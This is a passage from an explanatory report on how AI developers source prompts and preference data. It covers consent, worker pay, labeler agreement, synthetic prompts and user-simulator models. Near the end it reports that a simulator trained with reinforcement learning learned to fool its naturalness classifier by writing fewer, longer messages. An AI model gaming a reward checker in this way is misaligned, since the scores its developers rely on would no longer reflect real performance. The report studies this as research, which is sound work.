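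Matching the mix of categories does not remove differences between the prompts within them. Suh and Chang selected parts of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with the same mix of tasks, subjects, kinds of follow-up and lengths. A classifier could still tell the two apart 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.7% before the matching and 50% for guessing. Matching the collections on the classifier's own scores worked better, and also shrank most of the differences in their mix of categories. A developer with even a modest sample of prompts from the intended users could train such a classifier and pick the public prompts that most resemble that sample, but selection cannot supply kinds of prompt that the public collection lacks.

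### Consent and privacy

Companies' terms determine whose conversations they can train on. OpenAI lets people with individual ChatGPT accounts opt out of training. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would start training on conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions, unless users opted out. If users allowed training, it would keep their conversations for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change did not apply to business customers or to developers using its API.

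Critics objected that the switch in Anthropic's notice allowed training by default, so many people might agree without thinking about it. Anthropic replied that users could change the setting at any time and that it would filter out or obscure sensitive data. But opting out later affects only future training, because the company can't easily remove a conversation's influence from a finished model.

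Asking people to opt in makes consent clearer but can make the sample less representative. WildChat's users all agreed to share their conversations, and they were very unusual. Opt-outs can distort a sample too. If lawyers and doctors opt out more often than students, their prompts will be underrepresented in the training data. Chatterji and colleagues excluded everyone who had opted out, as well as minors, people who weren't logged in and deleted conversations, so OpenAI's published figures can't be used to measure how much the excluded groups differ from the rest.

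Even people who agree to share their conversations may disclose more than they intend. By mid-2025, most of the donors Karnam and colleagues studied had revealed personal data to ChatGPT, and the kinds of data had become more varied. WildChat users agreed to publication but still included sensitive details. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that WildChat's creators removed more of this information after other researchers alerted them. A user's consent doesn't cover other people, such as a colleague whose email the user pastes in.

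Stricter filtering removes more personal details but leaves prompts that no user would write. Suh and Chang found name placeholders in 28.2% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations they examined, while WildChat's redaction markers appeared in about 1%. Developers could replace the placeholders with invented names, which would keep the prompts natural without restoring the original details.

The safeguards in companies' usage studies don't settle the objections to training, because training requires the text of the conversations. In the OpenAI study, one program removed personal information, another classified the messages, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories. Anthropic's system summarizes conversations and groups them before researchers see the results. These safeguards also prevent outsiders from checking the companies' figures, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* argues there is reason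 to doubt what the companies disclose.

Researchers can get prompts from a more independent source by paying people for their existing chat histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses over 1.1 million prompts from the ChatGPT and Gemini conversations of 2,626 people in the United States. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for each history and promised to keep the data from third parties and delete them within three years of finishing the research. These promises protect the participants, but they also prevent other developers from training on the data.

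## How are people recruited to write prompts and compare answers?

Developers usually recruit people through a freelancing site or a data company, test them, and revise their instructions as the first results come in. These instructions and the rules for discarding disputed judgements help determine whose preferences end up in the data. By 2026, AI companies had spent billions of dollars on professionals who write difficult tasks and the criteria for grading the answers.

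### Choosing and screening workers

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political passages, and researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers.
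- They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which researchers rated from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average rating of 6 on the third. It used the last part to assemble a team with broad coverage, since it couldn't legally hire by demographic group. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small to stay in close contact with everyone. Testing for agreement with researchers favors people who already share the researchers' judgement. The team also didn't represent users as a whole. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35.

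Anthropic did much less screening for its first large collection of conversations, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The team invited experienced US workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data, so the researchers read samples of those workers' conversations and kept the best writers. They assumed that people who wrote well would also judge well. When the researchers later compared their own judgements with the workers', the two matched only about 63% of the time.

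How workers were paid also affected the work. Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers, paid per task, produced data much faster than its Upwork contractors, who could work by the hour. But the team found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations with hourly pay.

### A six-week contract

Most large collections now go through a vendor that recruits and manages the workers. Lambert describes a fairly small contract for preference data, worth about $500,000 and lasting six weeks.

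Finding a vendor can be hard because vendors have a limited supply of skilled workers and favor buyers with large budgets or famous names. Buyers may have to reserve workers weeks in advance for mathematics or coding. Vendors often discount the first batches to attract new buyers. The standard contract may forbid buyers from publishing the data, and some buyers have had to threaten legal action to get what they paid for.

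The buyer and vendor then agree on written instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases. The vendor delivers a batch each week. In the first weeks, the buyer checks the judgements, corrects misunderstandings and revises the instructions, so it discards more of the early batches than of later ones. Lambert says the data should be visibly improving the model by week four or five.

If the six batches are equal in size and the buyer discards half of the first two, a quarter of the next two and none of the last two, it keeps 75% of the data, and each usable comparison costs a third more than the contract price. The buyer also needs its training and testing software ready before the first delivery, or it can't tell the vendor what to change. Llama 2's developers repeated this kind of cycle over many batches as their model changed. Instruction data are less urgent to collect, because people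 can write the answers before the developer has a model whose answers can be compared.

### What the instructions ask for

OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they graded the model in the final tests. The training data therefore reflected different priorities from those used to grade the model.

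A reasonable instruction can also have an unwanted effect. OpenAI asked labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction contributed to this hedging, because the reward model learned to favor it.

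Instructions also tell workers which prompts to skip. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public preference dataset from Nvidia whose workers skipped requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. They also skipped requests that needed recent information or an answer of more than 2,000 words. These rules avoid judgements that workers may not be qualified to make, but also exclude subjects people often ask about, such as health and finance.

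### Three ways to write prompts

Labelers wrote free, example-based (an instruction with several worked cases) and scenario-based (starting from an applicant's planned use) prompts for InstructGPT. Free prompts are the easiest to collect, but they depend on what workers happen to think of. Anthropic sent its workers suggestions, such as asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points or pasting in a long document and asking questions about it. Such suggestions add variety but also make the researchers' ideas more common in the data. Scenario-based prompts are more closely linked to actual use, although applicants may not do what they planned.

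Example-based prompts can make a dataset look more varied than it is. OpenAI could turn one instruction with many worked cases into several training examples by selecting different cases for each. Labelers' prompts made up 89% of the 12,725 examples in InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning, but some of them shared an instruction. Labelers' prompts averaged 437 tokens and their answers 38, while customers' prompts averaged 153 tokens and their answers 88. In the later stages, customers supplied 80% of the reward model's training prompts and all the prompts for RLHF.

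### Two answers or a ranking

Anthropic's workers chose between two answers, while OpenAI's ranked between four and nine. A ranking of K answers contains

K × (K − 1) / 2

pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. This saves time, because a labeler reads the prompt once and each answer appears in several comparisons.

But the pairs aren't independent. If a labeler mistakenly ranks the best of four answers last, three of the six pairs are wrong. OpenAI's reward model also overfitted when the team shuffled all the pairs together, because each answer then appeared in many separate training steps. The team solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step.

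Rating scales differ mainly in whether they allow a tie. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with an eight-point scale that forces a choice. If two answers are equally good, a forced choice is nearly random. OpenAI encouraged ties. Anthropic used an eight-point scale without a tie, told workers to choose one of the middle buttons for similar answers, and then discarded the weakest preferences.

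HelpSteer3's workers also could not record a tie. They chose one of six values from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), excluding 0, or marked neither answer as valid. Scale AI's workers, who judged English and coding tasks, mostly gave values near −2 or 2, while Translated's workers, who judged other languages, gave more values near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its workers to give firmer judgements. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, making the answers closer in quality.

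### Who should judge a conversation?

Anthropic's workers talked with a model. After each message they saw two answers and chose one, and the conversation continued from that answer. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons, including some that depended on earlier turns.

The worker who wrote the prompt knew what it meant, whereas OpenAI's labelers had to work out the intentions of customers they had never met. But a worker may prefer an answer to their own prompt because it agrees with them. Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, asks whether someone else should judge the answers to avoid sycophancy. That is hard to do in a live conversation, which can't continue until the second person has chosen an answer.

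HelpSteer3 avoids the delay by using stored conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT and asking workers to judge only the last answer. It keeps the users' messages but replaces ChatGPT's earlier answers with text from other models, so a user's reply may refer to something that no longer appears in the conversation. HelpSteer3 instructs workers to judge how well the final answer deals with such cases.

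For its safety data, Anthropic asked workers to provoke harmful behavior and choose the more harmful of two answers, so each choice moved the conversation further in a harmful direction. This was useful for finding failures, but it gave the model little practice at recovering with a good answer. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to continue the conversation from the better answer.

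### Four datasets compared

Volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations in OpenAssistant, including the assistant's answers (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). Databricks, a software company, had its own staff write the prompts and answers in Dolly, also from 2023. The table compares these datasets with the two preference datasets.

| Dataset | Workforce | Size | Languages | Main quality rules |
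|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conversations | About 30 regular paid workers, plus others for safety tasks | 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons | English | Researchers read samples of workers' writing and dropped weak preferences |
| OpenAssistant | More than 13,500 volunteers | 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings | 35 | Several people reviewed and ranked messages, and moderators removed bad ones |
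| Dolly | Thousands of employees | More than 15,000 prompts with answers | English | Contributors could use Wikipedia for some tasks but no other website or generative AI |
| HelpSteer3 | More than 6,400 paid workers in 77 countries and regions | 40,476 comparisons | 14, including English | Three to five people judged each pair, and the team removed outlying labels |

OpenAssistant broke the work into small steps so that nobody had to finish a whole conversation. One volunteer wrote a prompt, others checked it, and different people wrote and ranked the replies. Writing prompts was so popular that the project held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. As a result, 78% of its conversation trees consist of a single prompt, and only 10,968 of the 66,497 trees are complete. The project used a voting method based on pairwise preferences to merge several people's rankings of the same replies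 into one.

Volunteers earned points for completing tasks and more points when others ranked their replies highly. The few moderators used a separate list of the contributors who drew the most complaints to decide whom to check. The volunteers still weren't representative. English and Spanish dominate the data, a small group wrote a large share of the messages, and most of the 270 people who answered a survey were men.

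Databricks had a legal reason for using its employees. An earlier version of its model was trained on text generated with OpenAI's service, whose terms prohibited using it to build a competitor. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the company therefore ran a contest among its 5,000 employees to produce data it could use commercially. They wrote examples for seven kinds of task from the InstructGPT paper, plus a free-form category. This list may have kept the mix of tasks closer to customers' use, but employees of a single software company chose the details.

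HelpSteer3 required more specialized workers, including software engineers for code and people with relevant degrees for science and engineering tasks. Reward models trained on its data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 points above the best earlier results. Its prompts were also longer and more varied than those in the team's previous dataset, so the improvement can't be attributed to specialist workers alone.

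### Measuring agreement

To check judgements, developers can give the same comparison to several workers, or mix in items for which researchers have already chosen an answer. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two people who guess will also agree fairly often, so a common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

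If there are two options and each labeler chooses each one half the time, chance agreement is 50%. The corrected figure, κ, for InstructGPT is (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.45. Labelers would get this score if they always agreed on 45% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. If ties counted as a third option, chance agreement would be lower and κ would be higher. With the same two-option assumption, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers gives a κ of 0.26.

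HelpSteer3's κ of 0.89 isn't comparable with an ordinary κ, because Wang and colleagues used a version that penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones and calculated it after filtering the labels. For each pair of answers, they kept the three labels closest to each other and removed the pair if those three were more than two points apart. They also removed any pair if at least one worker had said neither answer was valid.

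If four workers give −2, 1, 2 and 2, the team drops the −2, averages the others and rounds the result to 2. The finished record doesn't show that one worker preferred the first answer. If only three workers had judged the pair, giving −2, 1 and 2, the team would have removed the item.

An item with five labels always passes this test, because at least three of the five workers will prefer the same answer, and labels on the same side of the scale are at most two points apart. Even if all five labels were random, the filter would leave three that look fairly consistent. The high κ is therefore partly a result of the filter, although the reward models' scores show that the remaining judgements are useful.

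Items with known answers work best when everyone judges the same material. Anthropic found them hard to use because its workers held open-ended conversations with models that kept changing. Anthropic also had workers review each other's choices, but those who discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores. Dropping these workers would have made the labels look more reliable but removed the hardest conversations.

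### Errors and differences of values

An agreement rate can't show why people disagree. Suppose every pair has one better answer, and each labeler independently identifies it with probability q. They will agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

If labelers make errors independently and at the same rate, 72.6% agreement implies that each is right about 84% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels would then raise accuracy to about 93%, so paying for more labels would correct many errors.

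Now suppose nobody makes errors, and on every pair 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other. The agreement rate is the same, but a majority vote would hide the minority's preference rather than correct mistakes. To save money, OpenAI had most InstructGPT comparisons labeled by only one person, so it often couldn't tell which pairs were disputed.

Developers can tell these cases apart to some extent. A worker who answers differently when shown the same pair a month later was probably careless or found the choice close. If members of one group consistently prefer different answers from everyone else, they may have different values. Disagreements can also be about facts, such as whether a program runs, or about taste, such as whether a joke is funny.

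To test whether personal differences between labelers mattered, Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested the models on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new group, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose judgements had been in the training data. This small gap suggests that individual tastes had a limited effect among these labelers, but they had all passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

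The team notes that the average preference may be the wrong target. When a text mainly affects a minority group, for example, a developer may want to give more weight to labelers from that group. HelpSteer3's rule of dropping outliers gives those labelers less weight if they are outnumbered.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. If they all prefer an answer that cites a made-up source, agreement will be high but the data will still be wrong.

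### When workers submit a model's text

Workers can use a chatbot to write answers or choose between them. The developer then pays for human data but gets text or judgements from an unknown model, with that model's habits and mistakes.

In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for a summarizing task. They tracked keystrokes and trained a classifier to detect machine-written summaries. In a larger follow-up the same year, they and other researchers estimated a rate of about 30%. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to copy and paste cut that rate by about half. These estimates are old and come from one kind of task, so they don't show how common the practice is among the specialists vendors hire now. Chatbots have since become much better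 and more popular, which gives workers more reason to use them.

Banning workers from using generative AI is weak protection on its own. Databricks told its employees not to use it, and HelpSteer3's instructions prohibited copying text from it. Scale AI and Translated also took steps to enforce the HelpSteer3 rule, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often workers broke it. They asked workers to justify each preference in one or two sentences, which discourages random clicking, though a chatbot can write the justification too. OpenAssistant labels 8,576 of its messages as synthetic, and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some volunteers may have used automated tools for other messages.

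### Professionals, rubrics and agent tasks

As models improved, ordinary writing became less useful as a standard. In 2022, Anthropic's workers already preferred its model's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues caution that this may not hold for real-world tasks. By 2026, according to Lambert, developers wanted people mainly for writing prompts and for tasks that were still difficult for the best models.

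One example is Katya, a pseudonymous writer who had lost content marketing work to AI. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes how she joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. After an interview with an AI system, she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions that users might ask, then ideal answers, and finally detailed lists of what made an answer good. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

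Such a list, known as a rubric, lets developers train models on work that a program can't check. Suppose a lawyer writes a task about a contract and gives 5 points for finding an illegal clause, 3 for explaining the risk and 2 for proposing new wording. An answer that does everything except explain the risk scores 7 out of 10. A model judge can apply the rubric to any number of new answers, whereas a preference label covers only the two answers that the worker saw. Rubrics therefore suit reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new answers, as long as the judge scores each criterion accurately.

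If the prompt is for an agent, the professional may also need to help build an environment for it to act in, such as a mock inbox and a set of case files. The rubric then has to cover the agent's actions as well as its final message.

Mercor reported in August 2026 that it paid 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each a day, or roughly three hours' pay at the $45 an hour in the advertisement that led Katya to the company. Specialists can earn $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

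Advertised rates vary widely for similar work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count by the job board AITraining.jobs, compared platforms' typical offers to US residents on December 4, 2026. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI offered $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. These categories are broad, and an advertisement doesn't show how many hours of work a person will get.

Many data workers earn far less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, including people who rate search results. They earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Three unpaid hours would reduce the typical worker's effective rate to about $13.60 an hour. The sample is small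 and may overrepresent people with complaints, but it shows that low pay isn't confined to poorer countries.

Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, describes a worker in Colombia who earned 5 to 25 cents per task. Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, was offering specialists $30 to $50 an hour. Workers have sued Scale AI in the United States over unpaid wages, their status as contractors and exposure to disturbing material. The company declined to comment on the cases but said it pays at least the local minimum wage, warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them stop a task at any time.

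Poor working conditions can also damage the data. In the US survey, 87% of workers said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time per task felt that it was often too short for accurate work. Katya never learned which company's model she was training or what the project was for, so she couldn't know which users' questions hers were meant to resemble. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and then canceled it. Her next assignment was to grade real conversations, in which many of the users seemed to be practicing English. It began with a training call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

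## Can models write prompts that resemble real ones?

Language models can write prompts on about as wide a range of subjects as users do, but their prompts are usually longer, clearer and more complete. In the few experiments that used the same model to answer both kinds of prompt, training on people's prompts gave better chat results. Model-written (synthetic) prompts are most useful for filling gaps in what users supply.

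### Growing a set from seed tasks

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used GPT-3, a base model, to turn 175 tasks written by people into about 52,000.

1. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six by people and two it had generated earlier, and had it write new ones.
2. GPT-3 then wrote an input, where the task needed one, and an answer. For classification tasks it chose the label first, because it otherwise tended to write inputs that all fitted the same label.
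3. A program discarded any new instruction whose ROUGE-L similarity to an existing one was 0.7 or more. The rest joined the pool.

ROUGE-L measures shared wording:

ROUGE-L = 2 × (longest run of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed) / (total words in both texts).

"Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the moon" share five words in order, so they score 10/12, or 0.83, and the program drops the second. It keeps "Describe the sea in verse", which scores only 0.36 against the first, although it means the same thing.

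When one of the researchers checked 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the examples were entirely sound. Alpaca's 52,000 examples came from the same method with a stronger OpenAI model.

*Evol-Instruct*, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), makes existing prompts harder. ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's prompts in four rounds, each time using one of six operations chosen at random. The operations are adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more reasoning, adding complicated input such as a block of data, and replacing the prompt with a rarer one from the same field. "Suggest a dinner recipe" might become "Suggest a dinner recipe without nuts that takes under 30 minutes", and a later round might add a budget.

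The instructions for adding a constraint limited each rewrite to 10 to 20 extra words, because the team expected a dataset full of extremely complex prompts to harm the model. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) later found that overly complex prompts lowered performance. Training on prompts rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter model gave better results on IFEval, a test of following exact constraints, than training on prompts rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model.

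### Personas and empty user turns

Persona-based generation varies the imagined user. Tencent's PersonaHub has a billion descriptions of people derived from web data, according to *Polypersona* (2025), and Tencent has released 200,000 of them. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), the model receives a random persona and a sample conversation as a style guide, and must write an opening message to an AI assistant on a different subject. If the persona is a night-shift nurse, for instance, the model might write a request for help planning meals around a changing schedule.

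Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, generated prompts without seed tasks or personas. They ended the input right after the marker that opens the user's turn, and Llama 3 wrote a user message, such as a question about which material to use for building a nest. They then sent this message back in the usual way to get an answer. Adding a system message that describes a mathematics tutor, for example, steers the model toward mathematics. To continue a conversation, they added another user marker after the answer, though the smaller model sometimes failed to stay in the user's role.

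The method's success is surprising because developers usually mask prompts during training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes the distribution of prompts anyway. The method produced 4 million prompts, and more than half of those in the larger Llama model's set are requests for information.

### What open pipelines use now

Recent open pipelines mix these methods with real prompts. Lambert's list of standard uses for models includes writing new prompts from seed examples and modifying existing ones. The training mix in Feuer and Hegde's *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) combines about 247,000 WildChat conversations with new answers, 100,000 examples of academic multiple-choice questions, and 20,000 algebra problems that the Tülu 3 team generated with personas. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes Nvidia's open Nemotron chat data as synthetic dialogues that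 emphasize following instructions precisely.

Some pipelines start from real prompts and generate variations on them. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) infers a possible user, motive and document behind a real prompt, then generates similar situations for other web documents. FineInstructions turns real queries into templates. Other pipelines try to make synthetic prompts less polished. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) chooses a length, phrasing style, level of detail and amount of "surface noise" before generating each prompt, and makes about 30% of its prompts short. *PersonaFactory* (2026) uses a bank of personas to vary the style of user prompts.

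### Length, errors and ambiguity

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users on the same tasks. The researchers summarized what each user wanted in about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, then had models pursue the same goals with a chatbot. The table gives averages per conversation. UserLM is a model trained to imitate users.

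| Who wrote the user's messages | Turns | Words | Errors flagged by a grammar checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.0 | 150 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3, told to act as a human user | 4.3 | 309 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2, told to act as a human user | 5.0 | 659 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2, given a persona suited to the task | 7.0 | 2,102 | 6.5 |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 10.8 |

GPT-5.2 made about as many errors as real users, but in more than four times as much text. With the tailored personas, the messages were even longer, and all three chat models tested revealed personal details even less realistically. Personas may widen the range of subjects, but they also make a model more likely to keep mentioning the identity it was given.

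The chat models also gave much more positive feedback than real users and often expressed joy. Their requests differed too. In conversations about job applications, real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, while GPT-4o-mini often asked how to improve a résumé.

Real prompts leave out more than model-written ones do. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, found that real users' first messages covered 56% of what they wanted, while first messages from two chat models playing users covered 70% to 77%. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) likewise found that, on three of four datasets, synthetic questions were more specific and technical than people's, which were more general or vague.

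Model-written queries can differ from real ones even when their average length is similar. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared real and model-written queries for a Danish search system. Real queries averaged 7.0 words, while GPT-5.2's averaged 21.5. Another model produced keyword queries that averaged 6.5 words, but only 0.2% of them were single words, compared with 8.8% of real queries.

### Repeated openings and range of subjects

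Chat models also tend to start conversations in similar ways. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives two examples in which a Mistral chat model continued a real conversation as the user. It asked "What can you do?" both times. The real users had asked which version the chatbot was and whether it knew llama.cpp, a program for running models.

Larger samples show the same tendency. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) compared the words in pairs of opening messages. On its measure, which rises as pairs share fewer words, real users scored 94% and GPT-4o scored 74%. Asking for several prompts at once may reduce repetition. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that generating 20 classification examples per request, instead of one, cut a measure of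 repeated phrasing by 25% to 28%.

The range of subjects differs less. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* turned 10,000 prompts from each dataset into vectors and calculated

diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity between all pairs.

On a measure of how much prompts differ from one another, WildChat scored 0.93, Magpie 0.92 and Evol-Instruct 0.88. A high score doesn't mean that the prompts cover the subjects users ask about. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that randomly chosen real users from WildChat were not necessarily more diverse than the users in recent synthetic datasets, but that a filtered selection of 5,000 was.

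Models can cover a source more evenly than people do. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) found that people writing questions about a text mostly asked about its beginning, while models drew on more of the text but also copied more of its wording.

### Changing only the prompts

*WizardLM* and *Magpie* both reported better results with synthetic prompts than with real ones. WizardLM was compared with Vicuna, a model trained on ShareGPT conversations, using 70,000 training examples for each. In human comparisons, WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 points higher on a test its team had built to include more difficult prompts, and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own test. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the prompts, because the answers differed too. Magpie's answers came from Llama 3, while those in WildChat's real conversations came from older OpenAI models.

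Changing only the answers can cause larger differences than these. Feuer and Hegde had six models answer WildChat prompts and trained the same base model separately on each set of answers. The resulting models' AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 13% to 41%.

Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, took the models that had answered Magpie's prompts and had them answer opening prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on each set, using equal numbers of examples, and tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

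| Answering model | Examples | Magpie prompts | People's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap solely to the prompts. Selection may explain some of it, because they kept only the highest-scoring examples from a pool of about 453,000 (11% of the pool in the first comparison). Better answers also helped far more than better prompts. Replacing the best original answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M with answers from Llama-3.1-405B raised the score from 4.15 to 6.82.

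*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* supports the same ranking with a different synthetic method. When the same model answered all the prompts, ShareGPT's prompts gave better results than prompts inferred from web pages, which beat Alpaca's. ShareGPT's advantage remained with a subset of its prompts that had the same average length as the inferred ones.

### When synthetic prompts are the better choice

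Synthetic data did better in one of Ma and colleagues' other comparisons. OLMo 2 scored 6.85 after training on a Magpie dataset and 6.49 after training on people's prompts. However, the Magpie dataset had multi-turn conversations, while the other had only single exchanges. The model trained on people's prompts was still ahead on the first turn. The answers in the two datasets also came from different Llama models. The result suggests that synthetic follow-up messages are better than none, but the comparison didn't test them against real ones.

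Models may be good at writing prompts with exact constraints and mathematics prompts. Users write few of these, and a program can often check the answers. For example, a developer can generate thousands of requests for exactly three bullet points without the letter "q" instead of waiting for users to write them. Feuer and Hegde included synthetic algebra in their mix, but they chose the ingredients by judgement and didn't compare it with real algebra questions, so their choice isn't evidence that synthetic algebra is better.

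Making prompts realistic can also make them less useful. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) used synthetic shopping queries to train a program that extracts search conditions. Most real queries were a few keywords, but closer resemblance to them did not account for the program's improvement. Shortening the synthetic queries seems to have caused errors by removing words such as "under", which often express a condition like a price limit.

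### Models trained to imitate users

Naous and colleagues at Microsoft trained UserLM to write the user's messages rather than the chatbot's. It learned from about 344,000 WildChat conversations, with the chatbot's answers and a brief, general summary of what the user wants as context. It also learned when to end the conversation. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from a chat model, probably because chat models have already learned to write like assistants.

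The table compares opening messages, and its last column shows how well each model predicted the end of a conversation. The confidence figures in the third column come from a program that detects machine-written text.

| Source of user messages | Difference in wording between pairs | Average confidence that a person wrote them | Accuracy at ending conversations (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 3% | 1 |
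| UserLM, 8 billion parameters | 95% | 80% | 64 |
| Real users | 94% | 90% | – |

UserLM's messages are therefore much closer to real ones than a chat model's, and they are also harder for an assistant to handle. GPT-4o, acting as the assistant on mathematics and coding tasks, scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Some of that drop may come from UserLM's mistakes, since it left out more of the required information than GPT-4o did and often added requirements that were not in the task.

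Liu and colleagues also found UserLM the most realistic simulator overall, although its training data overlapped with their test conversations. It still wrote too little and used a much smaller vocabulary than real users. Its messages were short partly because the recommended settings reject any over 25 words.

Later models try to imitate more than wording. *HumanLM* (2026) argues that plain imitation captures surface language and misses more important features of users, and *UserLM-R1* (2026) adds a reasoning step. UserLM-2.0, by Gul and colleagues, adds reinforcement learning with the reward

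quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that its messages express, and termination rewards stopping at the right time. A small classifier scores naturalness by judging whether the messages came from a real user. When the classifier was fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing fewer, longer messages, so the team retrained the classifier every 25 steps.

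A conversation counted as valid if it passed the quality check, covered at least 80% of the requirements, ended properly and passed as human on at least one of three detectors. 46% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14% for the best earlier simulator, 7% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 80% for real users. On tasks with seven requirements, the rate was 13% for UserLM-2.0 and 82% for real users.

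UserLM-2.0 is still easy to recognize. A detector trained on its conversations gave them an average 9% probability of being real, compared with 96% for real ones. Before reinforcement learning, the simulator's average was 25%, so the extra training improved how well it followed the task more than how well it passed for a person. "Real" here means resembling WildChat's users, who are unusual, in chats without tools. Naous and colleagues suggest using simulated users to create training data, but they only used them to test assistants, so their experiments don't show that more realistic prompts would train a better assistant.

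### Does repeated synthetic training narrow the data?

If developers train each model on the previous model's output, rare subjects and styles may gradually disappear. Researchers call this model collapse. Suppose 5% of real prompts are of one unusual kind, and each new model writes them 20% less often than they occur in its training data. After five rounds their share is 1.6%, and after ten it is 0.5%.

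Now suppose real prompts make up half of every new dataset. The share in the next round is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.8 × (current share),

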